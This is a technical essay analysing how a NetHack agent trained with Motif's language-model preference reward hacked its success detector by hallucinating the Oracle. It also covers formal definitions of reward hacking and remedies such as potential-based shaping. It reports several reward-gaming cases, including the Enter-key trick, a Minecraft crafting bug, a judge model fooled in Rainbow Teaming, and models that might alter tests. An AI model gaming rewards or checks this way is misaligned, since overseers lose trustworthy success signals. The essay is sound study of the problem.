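When the researchers described the case online, a reader who knew NetHack well doubted the numbers. The game has about 385 types of monster. If each is equally likely to appear, a hallucinated monster looks like the Oracle once in 385 tries, and the chance of seeing her at least once in n tries is

1 − (384/385)ⁿ

Reaching 30% takes about 137 tries. If the monster changed its appearance once per turn, the agent would have to stand next to it for 137 turns without fighting back, which a beginner's character would be very unlikely to survive. The agent's pet would be safer to stand next to, but it keeps moving away, and the hallucination lasts only about 200 turns. Even an agent that spent all 200 turns next to a monster would see the Oracle only about 41% of the time, and in some games the agent would never find a yellow mold.

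One of Motif's two lead authors looked at the agent's behaviour again and replied that the agent doesn't wait for turns to pass. Pressing Enter redraws the hallucinated monsters without advancing the game's clock, so the monster can't attack between redraws. The agent can keep pressing Enter until the Oracle appears. At a one in 385 chance per press, about 270 presses give an even chance of success and about 1,150 give a 95% chance.

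This explanation answers the objection about odds and danger, but it differs from the paper's account, in which the agent needs luck to survive the encounter. With the Enter key, the agent needs little luck once it is hallucinating and next to a monster, so success probably depends mainly on finding a yellow mold and living long enough to eat it. However, the Enter key explanation comes from a comment in an online discussion, and the researchers didn't say how many of the successes relied on the key.

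The reader also pointed out that a player who stays on the first level will eventually starve. Klissarov and colleagues changed the eating controls so that pressing "y" makes the agent eat a random item from its inventory. This would help an agent survive thousands of turns on one level, and may help explain why the agents didn't starve.

The agent could probably eat the mold without the change, because NetHack has a separate question for corpses on the floor. The researchers describe it as a change to the environment, so it presumably applied to all their agents and doesn't explain why only some learned the trick. They report no runs without it, so its effect on the success rate is unknown.

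### Other rewards, prompts and detectors

Several other experiments help to show where the behaviour came from.

| Reward | Prompt | Success detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | None | Original | Never finds the Oracle |
| Preference reward only | Default | Original | Never finds the Oracle |
| Both | Default | Original | About 30% success, by hallucinating |
| Both | Reworded | Original | Goes down the dungeon to find her |
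| Both | Default | Rejects hallucinating agents | Succeeds, but less often |

RND, NovelD and E3B made no meaningful progress on the original task, with or without the task reward. Neither did the version of Motif in which every message is worth 1. That version also encouraged agents to seek out many different messages, so the language model's ranking of the messages, and not variety alone, led Motif's agents to the trick.

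A better ranking may even have made the hacking more common. Agents with the largest annotator succeeded most consistently on this task, mostly through hallucination. Klissarov and colleagues don't say how the agents with smaller annotators succeeded.

More surprisingly, agents trained with the reward from the reworded prompt learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle, even though the detector would still have accepted a hallucinated one. The reworded prompt kept the default prompt's sentence about good play and differed only in small ways. It called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", told the annotator to comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was most likely to show improvement with respect to the goal.

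The researchers explain that the wording changes the annotator's preferences, which change the reward and therefore what the agent learns. They don't report which messages gained or lost reward. The outcome may depend on which kind of success the agent happens to achieve first. Until then it receives no task reward, so even slight differences in the preference reward can decide where it spends its time. After a few successes, the large task reward makes the agent repeat whatever worked. If so, some of the agents trained with the reworded prompt might still have found the trick with more training or different luck. The researchers tried only one rewording, which isn't enough to show how often such a change would matter.

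The repaired task, oracle-sober, requires the agent to stand next to the Oracle while not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards with the default prompt still succeeded, though less often than before. So agents could learn the intended behaviour, but on the original task they had learned the trick instead. Agents trained on the preference reward alone did slightly better than the baselines. The researchers expect that naming the task in the prompt would help, because the Oracle is in only one of the dungeon's two branches and the annotator could then favour that branch.

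Motif claims to have made progress on a task that had defeated earlier methods. The 30% success rate doesn't support that claim, because those agents mostly didn't look for the real Oracle. Results on the repaired task do support it, though the success rate was lower.

The case has since become a standard example. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include it among 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. They give the success rate as 40% but don't explain why it differs from the 30% in the original paper. Klissarov and colleagues have published their training curves, so readers can check the figure. The 2026 account adds no experiments, so it isn't a replication.

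### The argument for misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call what happened misalignment by composition. They mean that an agent behaves badly when it optimises a combination of rewards, although each reward leads to good behaviour when an agent optimises it alone. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent trained only on the preference reward plays sensibly.
2. An agent trained only on the task reward does nothing wrong either.
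3. An agent trained on the sum cheats.

They conclude that the cheating comes from combining the rewards.

The third premise is well documented. The first is reasonable given how these agents played on the score task, and there is no sign that they tried to hallucinate.

The second premise is much weaker. The agent trained on the task reward never found the Oracle, real or hallucinated, so it never received a reward to learn from. It was harmless only because it was incompetent, and we can infer little from its behavior about whether the reward was safe.

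The premise is true if optimising a reward means training an agent for 2 billion steps, but probably false if it means finding the policy that earns the most, because the detector already rewarded the trick. The repaired task supports this reading. When agents had to reach the real Oracle, they succeeded less often than agents that could hallucinate her. The trick therefore earned more task reward than reaching the real Oracle, at least before discounting. An agent that received only the task reward but was skilled enough to use either method would have had the same reason to use the trick.

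A fairly simple test would be to train an agent on the preference reward, then switch that reward off and continue with the task reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate, that would show that it needed the skills it learned from the preference reward, but not the sum of the two rewards. Klissarov and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

Even if the second premise fails, the case shows that testing two rewards separately may not reveal how an agent will behave when they are added together. Here, separate tests would have shown one agent that played sensibly and another that achieved nothing.

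### Bad compromises and reachable flaws

A sum of rewards can lead to bad behaviour in at least two ways, and only one of them fits the oracle case.

The sum may favour a bad compromise. Suppose one reward pays an agent for killing things and another for staying healthy, and the agent can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Reward for kills | Reward for health | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight dangerous monsters | 10 | 0 | 10 |
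| Hide | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Attack harmless characters | 7 | 7 | 14 |

An agent trained perfectly on the reward for kills would fight monsters, and one trained perfectly on the reward for health would hide. Most people would accept either behaviour. An agent trained on the sum would attack harmless characters, because they give it many kills at little risk. Neither reward alone leads to this behaviour, so the example fully fits the definition of misalignment by composition.

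Which behaviour earns the most depends on how the two rewards are weighted. If the reward for health has x times the weight of the reward for kills, attacking harmless characters earns 7 + 7x, fighting monsters earns 10, and hiding earns 10x. Attacking harmless characters, the bad behaviour, earns the most only if x is between 3/7 and 7/3, or roughly 0.43 and 2.33. Outside that range, one of the two acceptable behaviours earns the most.

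The other possibility is that one reward gives the agent skills that let it reach a flaw in the other, even if the first reward gives nothing for exploiting that flaw. Suppose an agent plays a million games during training. If an unskilled agent would stumble on a trick that exploits the flaw once in 10 million games, it will probably never find it. A more skilled agent that would stumble on it once in 10,000 games will find it about a hundred times, which may be enough for training to reinforce it.

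The oracle case fits this second explanation. The task reward favoured the trick from the start, but an agent had to survive for a long time, kill a yellow mold and eat it before it could benefit. An agent with those skills could discover the rest by accident. If it spent 20 turns hallucinating next to monsters, whose appearance changed each turn, it would have about a 5% chance of seeing the Oracle. The trick was also a poor compromise between the two rewards, since the agent gave up fighting and ended its game early to get the task reward.

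Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers offered a similar explanation: the preference reward made the agent's search more powerful and exposed it to rarer parts of the game. They conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of such flaws just because earlier methods didn't find any.

On this explanation, the skills don't have to come from a reward. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, OpenAI researchers trained a Minecraft agent to imitate videos of people playing, then continued with reinforcement learning. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear there without being crafted. The agent couldn't use the item, but it still received the reward for obtaining it. This agent had no second reward. Imitating people had given it enough skill with the game's menus to find the bug.

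But more skill didn't always lead to more cheating. A version of the agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of people's games did not exploit the flaw. The OpenAI researchers think it had learned basic crafting more firmly, because people reliably make tables and simple tools at that stage. As with the reworded NetHack prompt, an agent's habits seem to affect whether it finds the intended method or the flaw first.

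The Minecraft agent also had a reason to give up its trick. A fake crafting table can't make a pickaxe, so the agent loses all the later rewards that require one. Once it had learned to earn those rewards often enough, crafting a real table earned more reward overall. NetHack's oracle task has no later rewards to lose, because the hallucinated Oracle earns the agent the full reward and ends the game.

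A developer can remove a bad compromise by changing the weights, but this is less reliable against a flaw in the detector, because the flaw remains whatever the weights are. Lowering the task reward's weight might make the trick less attractive, but it would also make finding the real Oracle less attractive. Repairing the detector removes this trick, though a more capable agent might find another.

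### A flaw that existed before any agent found it

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that makes the second premise easier to judge. They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent receives. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

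J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

In other words, the agent can earn more proxy reward by behaving worse.

Their main example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the reward is incomplete but unhackable, because the robot can never get more reward by cleaning fewer rooms. If it gets 1 for the attic and 0 for the others, the reward is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

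In the oracle task, the true reward depends on reaching the real Oracle, and the proxy is the detector's reward. Suppose an honest policy succeeds in 10% of games, and a policy that hallucinates succeeds in 30% according to the detector but never reaches the real Oracle. The honest policy is better by the true reward and worse by the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. This was true before anyone trained an agent with Motif, because the definition depends only on whether such policies exist, not on whether training will find them. Skalse and colleagues defined hackability this way because training is unpredictable, and an agent that seems stuck may suddenly find a different way to earn reward.

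Under this definition, adding two unhackable rewards can never produce a hackable one, even if the rewards are given different positive weights. If the sum is higher for a worse policy, at least one of the two rewards must be higher for it too, since the sum can't rise when neither reward does. That reward is therefore already hackable by itself.

This applies even to the example with the harmless characters. The reward for kills gives 7 for attacking them and 0 for hiding, although hiding is better. An agent trained perfectly on that reward would fight monsters for 10, so its behaviour wouldn't reveal the flaw. Misalignment by composition is therefore possible if "safe alone" means that the agent's final behaviour is acceptable. Defining it to mean that the reward is never higher for a worse policy than for a better one rules this out.

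The second standard is usually too strict to be useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including ones that act randomly, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Nearly every practical reward is hackable in this sense, so a developer can't use the label to identify which ones will cause trouble.

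*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition for this reason and argues that a better one should set a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting definition, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

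By this definition, whether the hallucinating agent's trick on the oracle task counts as reward hacking depends on which agent is the reference. An agent trained on the preference reward alone never reaches the Oracle, so its true reward is 0. The hallucinating agent's true reward is also close to 0, so the trick wouldn't count against that reference. It would count if the reference were an agent that sometimes reaches the real Oracle, such as one trained with the reworded prompt, because the hallucinating agent does worse than that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) has a broader definition that covers the trick without needing a reference, because it includes behaviour that maximises the proxy while bypassing the intended objective.

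The researchers have also called the trick wireheading, which means that an agent interferes with the signal that produces its reward instead of doing the task. Skalse and colleagues treat a similar idea, reward tampering, as a special case of reward hacking that includes interfering with sensors. The NetHack agent did something comparable when it changed what the map displayed, because the detector read the map. But the agent did this by eating a mold, which the game allows, and never touched the code that computed its reward.

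### Would it happen in chat models?

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that misalignment by composition may also occur in chat models, because developers often train these models on several rewards at once, and the rewards may conflict.

Both explanations could apply. Suppose one reward favours complete answers and another favours avoiding mistakes. Their sum might favour a bad compromise, such as long, vague answers that seem complete but contain little anyone could call wrong. Or suppose one reward trains a model to program well and another is given for passing tests. A better programmer may be able to alter the tests, just as the NetHack agent's survival skills let it reach the flaw in the detector.

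The language-model cases in *AI Finds A Way* show how single rewards can fail, not what happens when two are added together. In one, a team at OpenAI trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and it kept steering its text towards wedding parties. In another, Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a chat model give unsafe answers, and scored each prompt by how unsafe a second model judged the answer to be. The search found prompts that made the second model label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers then had a judge compare answers instead of scoring them, and Dharna and colleagues report that this method was harder to fool.

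Both of these flaws were in a learned model's judgment, whereas the flaw in the oracle task was in a handwritten check. If a chat model is trained on several learned rewards, each of them could have this kind of flaw. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that shortcuts learned in one setting may carry over to others, because a model can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. If so, one flawed reward in a sum could teach a model to look for flaws in the others.

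To test the conjecture directly, researchers would have to train copies of the same chat model on each reward separately and on the sum. The separate runs would have to continue until the models earned their rewards reliably. Otherwise a model might seem safe only because it had not learned to earn its reward, like the NetHack agent that never found the Oracle.

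## Whether the intrinsic reward can be added without changing the best policy

In the example with kills and health, adding a second reward made attacking harmless characters the best policy, although it wasn't the best policy under either reward alone. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a kind of added reward that never changes which policy is best.

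Their method starts with a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number, such as a guess at how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a clearly higher potential and loses when it moves to a lower one. For any Φ, adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the task reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless we know more about the environment.

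### Why the extra reward cancels out

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the three extra rewards are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) terms cancel, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so Φ(s₀) has no effect on which policy is best. In an endless game, the other term shrinks to zero because each step adds another factor of γ, which is less than 1.

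In a game that ends, the agent could gain by ending it in a state with a high potential. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) credits Grześ with correcting this by setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

With potential-based shaping, an agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing a door. Suppose the closed door has a potential of 0, the open door has a potential of 1, and γ is 0.99. Opening the door gives a reward of 0.99. Closing it gives a penalty of 1, which is discounted to 0.99 because it comes one step later, so the two cancel. If the agent instead received 1 for every opening and no penalty for closing, repeating the loop would give a total discounted reward of about 50. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered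 this problem in 1998, when an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop to keep collecting an extra reward.

The extra reward can still make learning much faster. If Φ were the true value function, the best action in every state would earn a total reward of 0 on average and every worse action would earn less, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. A bad potential can slow learning or mislead the agent for a while, but it can't change which policy is optimal.

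### Why Motif's and ELLM's rewards lack this form

Motif's reward resembles a value function, as Klissarov and colleagues note, citing the 1999 paper. But their agent receives the value itself rather than the change in value from one state to the next. It earns reward when "The door opens." appears and loses none of it when it closes the door or walks away. The rewards can cancel only if some are negative, and Motif's threshold removes nearly all negative rewards.

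The episodic count also makes the reward depend on the game's history as well as its current state. Like ELLM's rule against repetition, the count limits repeated rewards but doesn't subtract any already given. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) lists both systems among those without the guarantee. This matters less for ELLM because Du and colleagues turned off the task reward during pretraining, so there was no combined reward whose best policy could change.

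Weighting the task reward heavily doesn't remove the problem. On the oracle task, success gives a reward of 500 and a good message gives about 0.18. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can see such a message by taking a detour of one step. At 100 steps from the Oracle, the delay reduces the discounted task reward by about 1.83, so the detour lowers the total return. At 400 steps, discounting has reduced the 500 to about 9 and the delay reduces it by only 0.09, so the detour raises the total return.

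Motif's reward network also cannot simply serve as the potential, because it scores messages, which describe events and usually disappear at the next step. If Φ were 1.8 for "The door opens." and 0 for an empty message, the agent would gain 1.78 on opening the door and lose 1.8 one step later, even though the door was still open. A useful potential has to depend on something that lasts, such as the door being open.

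### What happens when the task reward dominates

Motif's agents scored best when the two rewards had about equal weight, and the gain disappeared as Klissarov and colleagues raised the task reward's weight. This is a problem for anyone who wants to preserve the best policy, because a heavier task reward should bring the best policy for the summed reward closer to the best policy for the score. The agents probably did better with equal weights because none of them came near the best policy, and the preference reward, by continuing to reward fighting and survival, led them to a better policy than the score did.

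A potential-based version of Motif would remove that lasting pull, since an agent would eventually learn that the extra reward adds up to the same amount whatever it does. This version might therefore lose some of the gain, but Klissarov and colleagues did not test it. They varied the weights on only one task, and equal weights don't give the two rewards equal influence, because game points and message values are in different units.

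### What the remedies guarantee

Forbes and colleagues convert an existing intrinsic reward into a potential-based one. The agent receives the reward as usual until the last step of the episode, when it loses everything it has collected, with each amount increased to make up for discounting. Suppose it receives 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. On the last step it loses 1/0.99² + 1/0.99, or about 2.03, so the discounted total of the intrinsic reward is exactly 0.

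The guarantee requires that the reward at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Motif's reward meets this condition, because its network is fixed and its count covers only earlier steps. Long games are a practical obstacle, though. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it would take a penalty of about 23,000 on the last step to cancel a reward of 1 on the first.

Even in short games, a large deduction from the reward at the end can teach the agent that the places it reaches late are bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus at each step so that the final deduction is close to 0 on average. They compared both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door and reach a goal. The bonus was α/n, where n counts visits to a state within the episode. The table gives the number of training steps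 each method needed and the average episode length afterwards.

| Method | Weak bonus: training steps | Weak bonus: episode length | Strong bonus: training steps | Strong bonus: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised conversion | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Conversion without normalising | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Did not learn | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
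| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Did not learn | – |

With the strong bonus (α = 0.025), the normalised conversion led to faster learning and shorter routes than the ordinary bonus. With the weak bonus (α = 0.005), the ordinary bonus led to the fastest learning, and training without a bonus gave the shortest routes. The strong-bonus setting also used a higher discount factor, which by itself made the task harder.

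The results also show that two methods with the same guarantee can perform very differently. In a second game, where the agent walks along a cliff, agents with an RND bonus never reached the goal. Agents with the unnormalised conversion never reached it either, while those with the normalised conversion did as well as agents with no bonus, even though the theorem covers both conversions.

Forbes and colleagues see an advantage in subtracting the bonus late, because the agent then takes a long time to learn that the bonus is worthless. The method relies on misleading the agent for a while, so the bonus stops helping if the agent finds out before it has solved the task.

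Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, maximise the sum of the task and intrinsic rewards on the condition that the agent earns as much task reward as the best possible policy would. The intrinsic reward could then only affect the choice between policies that are equally good at the task.

Nobody knows in advance how much the best policy earns, so their algorithm, EIPO, estimates it with a second policy trained on the task reward alone. Write π for the policy trained on both rewards, π_E for the second one, and J_E for expected task reward. The program adjusts an extra weight α on the task reward:

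α ← α − β × (J_E(π) − J_E(π_E))

Here β sets the size of the adjustment. The extra weight rises when π earns less task reward than π_E and falls when π earns more. To save game time, the program estimates the difference in task reward using play from only one of the policies. This works only if the two policies behave similarly.

Across 61 Atari games, EIPO with RND had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained on the task reward alone, while ordinary RND had a 49% chance. However, the strength of the guarantee depends on how well π_E performs. On the oracle task, the agent trained on the task reward alone never succeeded. If π_E performed like that agent, the required task reward would be zero and every policy would meet the condition.

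Fading out the intrinsic reward means lowering its weight to 0 during training, so the agent finishes by learning from the task reward alone. Forbes and colleagues accept that this preserves the best policy, but point out that the agent loses the bonus for part of the training. The agent may also keep habits it formed earlier. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fading improved on a constant weight, but EIPO had a 59% chance of beating the faded version. A fixed schedule suits some games badly. In *Carnival*, EIPO gave the intrinsic reward more influence near the end of training, and the agent's performance jumped.

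Researchers can also fade a policy-preserving reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a diversity reward for language models that solve reasoning problems. In theory, the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but on hard problems diversity is much easier to achieve than a correct answer. The researchers therefore cap the reward and reduce its weight over time, in case the model pursues diversity instead of correct answers.

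**Using the pretrained policy only to explore.** In ELLM's guided exploration, a new agent learns from the task reward alone while the pretrained agent chooses some of its actions. The intrinsic reward can affect what the new agent experiences, but it isn't part of that agent's objective, so it can't change which policy is best. DQN suits this setup because it can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another.

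Using separate policies to explore and to learn the task doesn't ensure good results. Chen and colleagues also tested Decoupled-RND, in which one policy explores with both rewards and another learns from the task reward. On games where RND normally helps, Decoupled-RND's mean normalised score was 1.5, compared with 427 for RND with the same scaling of the task reward. A few games with very large gains can dominate such an average, but the confidence intervals were far apart. Decoupled-RND also keeps its exploring policy close to its task policy, which ELLM's method doesn't do, so the result may be weak evidence about ELLM.

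### Language-model judgments as a potential

In 2026, several groups used a model's judgments as the potential instead of as the reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train a network r on a vision-language model's choices between images, much as SENSEI does, except that the model picks the image closer to a stated goal. The network's output becomes

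Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), or 0 if s ends the episode

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The factor of 0.9 matters because the agent loses its potential when the episode ends. Reaching the goal earns 1 and costs at most 0.9, so finishing always brings a positive reward.

Because an annotator's wrong choices can't change the best policy, Müller and Kudenko argue that a small, cheap annotator is good enough. They report faster learning on simulated robot tasks in Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, and more accurate labels were linked to larger gains. These results are the most direct evidence that a potential based on a model's preferences can help in practice. But each task had a stated goal, so the annotator could judge how close the robot was to reaching it, which is easier than judging what counts as progress in an open-ended game.

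Hounwanou and colleagues use a language model's progress score, from 0 to 1, as the potential. They tested the theory on a problem with three states in a row and a reward of 1 for reaching the last. The best policy stayed the same under four different potentials, even when their values were 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward.

The check appears to have left out the correction for episodes that end. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value was 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the final state must have kept its potential. If that potential had been −2, the agent would have done better to move back and forth forever than to finish. A score from 0 to 1 can't produce a negative potential, but in a game with several possible endings, even positive potentials could favour the wrong ending. Setting the final potential to 0 solves both problems.

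Hounwanou and colleagues do not claim a gain in performance and leave tests in Crafter and other environments for later. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also supplements a sparse reward for success with a potential based on a language model's estimate of progress, and proves that the best policies stay the same. NetHack would be a harder test because the annotator would have to judge lasting features of a game where most screens have no message.

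### When the task reward is wrong

All these guarantees are relative to the task reward, which may itself be wrong. In the oracle task, the original success detector accepted a hallucinated Oracle. If eating the mold to hallucinate one is the best way to earn that reward, adding a potential-based reward doesn't change that. A good potential might even help the agent learn to do it sooner.

The other remedies have the same limit. Suppose again that the detector records success in 10% of games for an honest policy and 30% for a hallucinating one. EIPO's condition would count the honest policy as a failure because it earns less task reward. Fading out the preference reward would leave the agent with only the flawed reward. An agent that learns only from the task reward would also learn the trick if the pretrained agent led it to a yellow mold often enough.

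Adding a potential-based reward to the task reward doesn't change which policy is best. This rules out bad compromises, like the one between kills and health, but it also rules out good ones. Agents trained on Motif's preference reward killed their pets much less often than agents trained on the game score. If the preference reward were used as a potential and the score remained the task reward, the best policy would be whatever earns the most points, even if that meant killing the pet.

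Developers therefore still have to repair the detector, as Klissarov and colleagues did when they required that the agent not be hallucinating. They also have to watch what trained agents do, because the success rate alone did not show that the agents were hallucinating.
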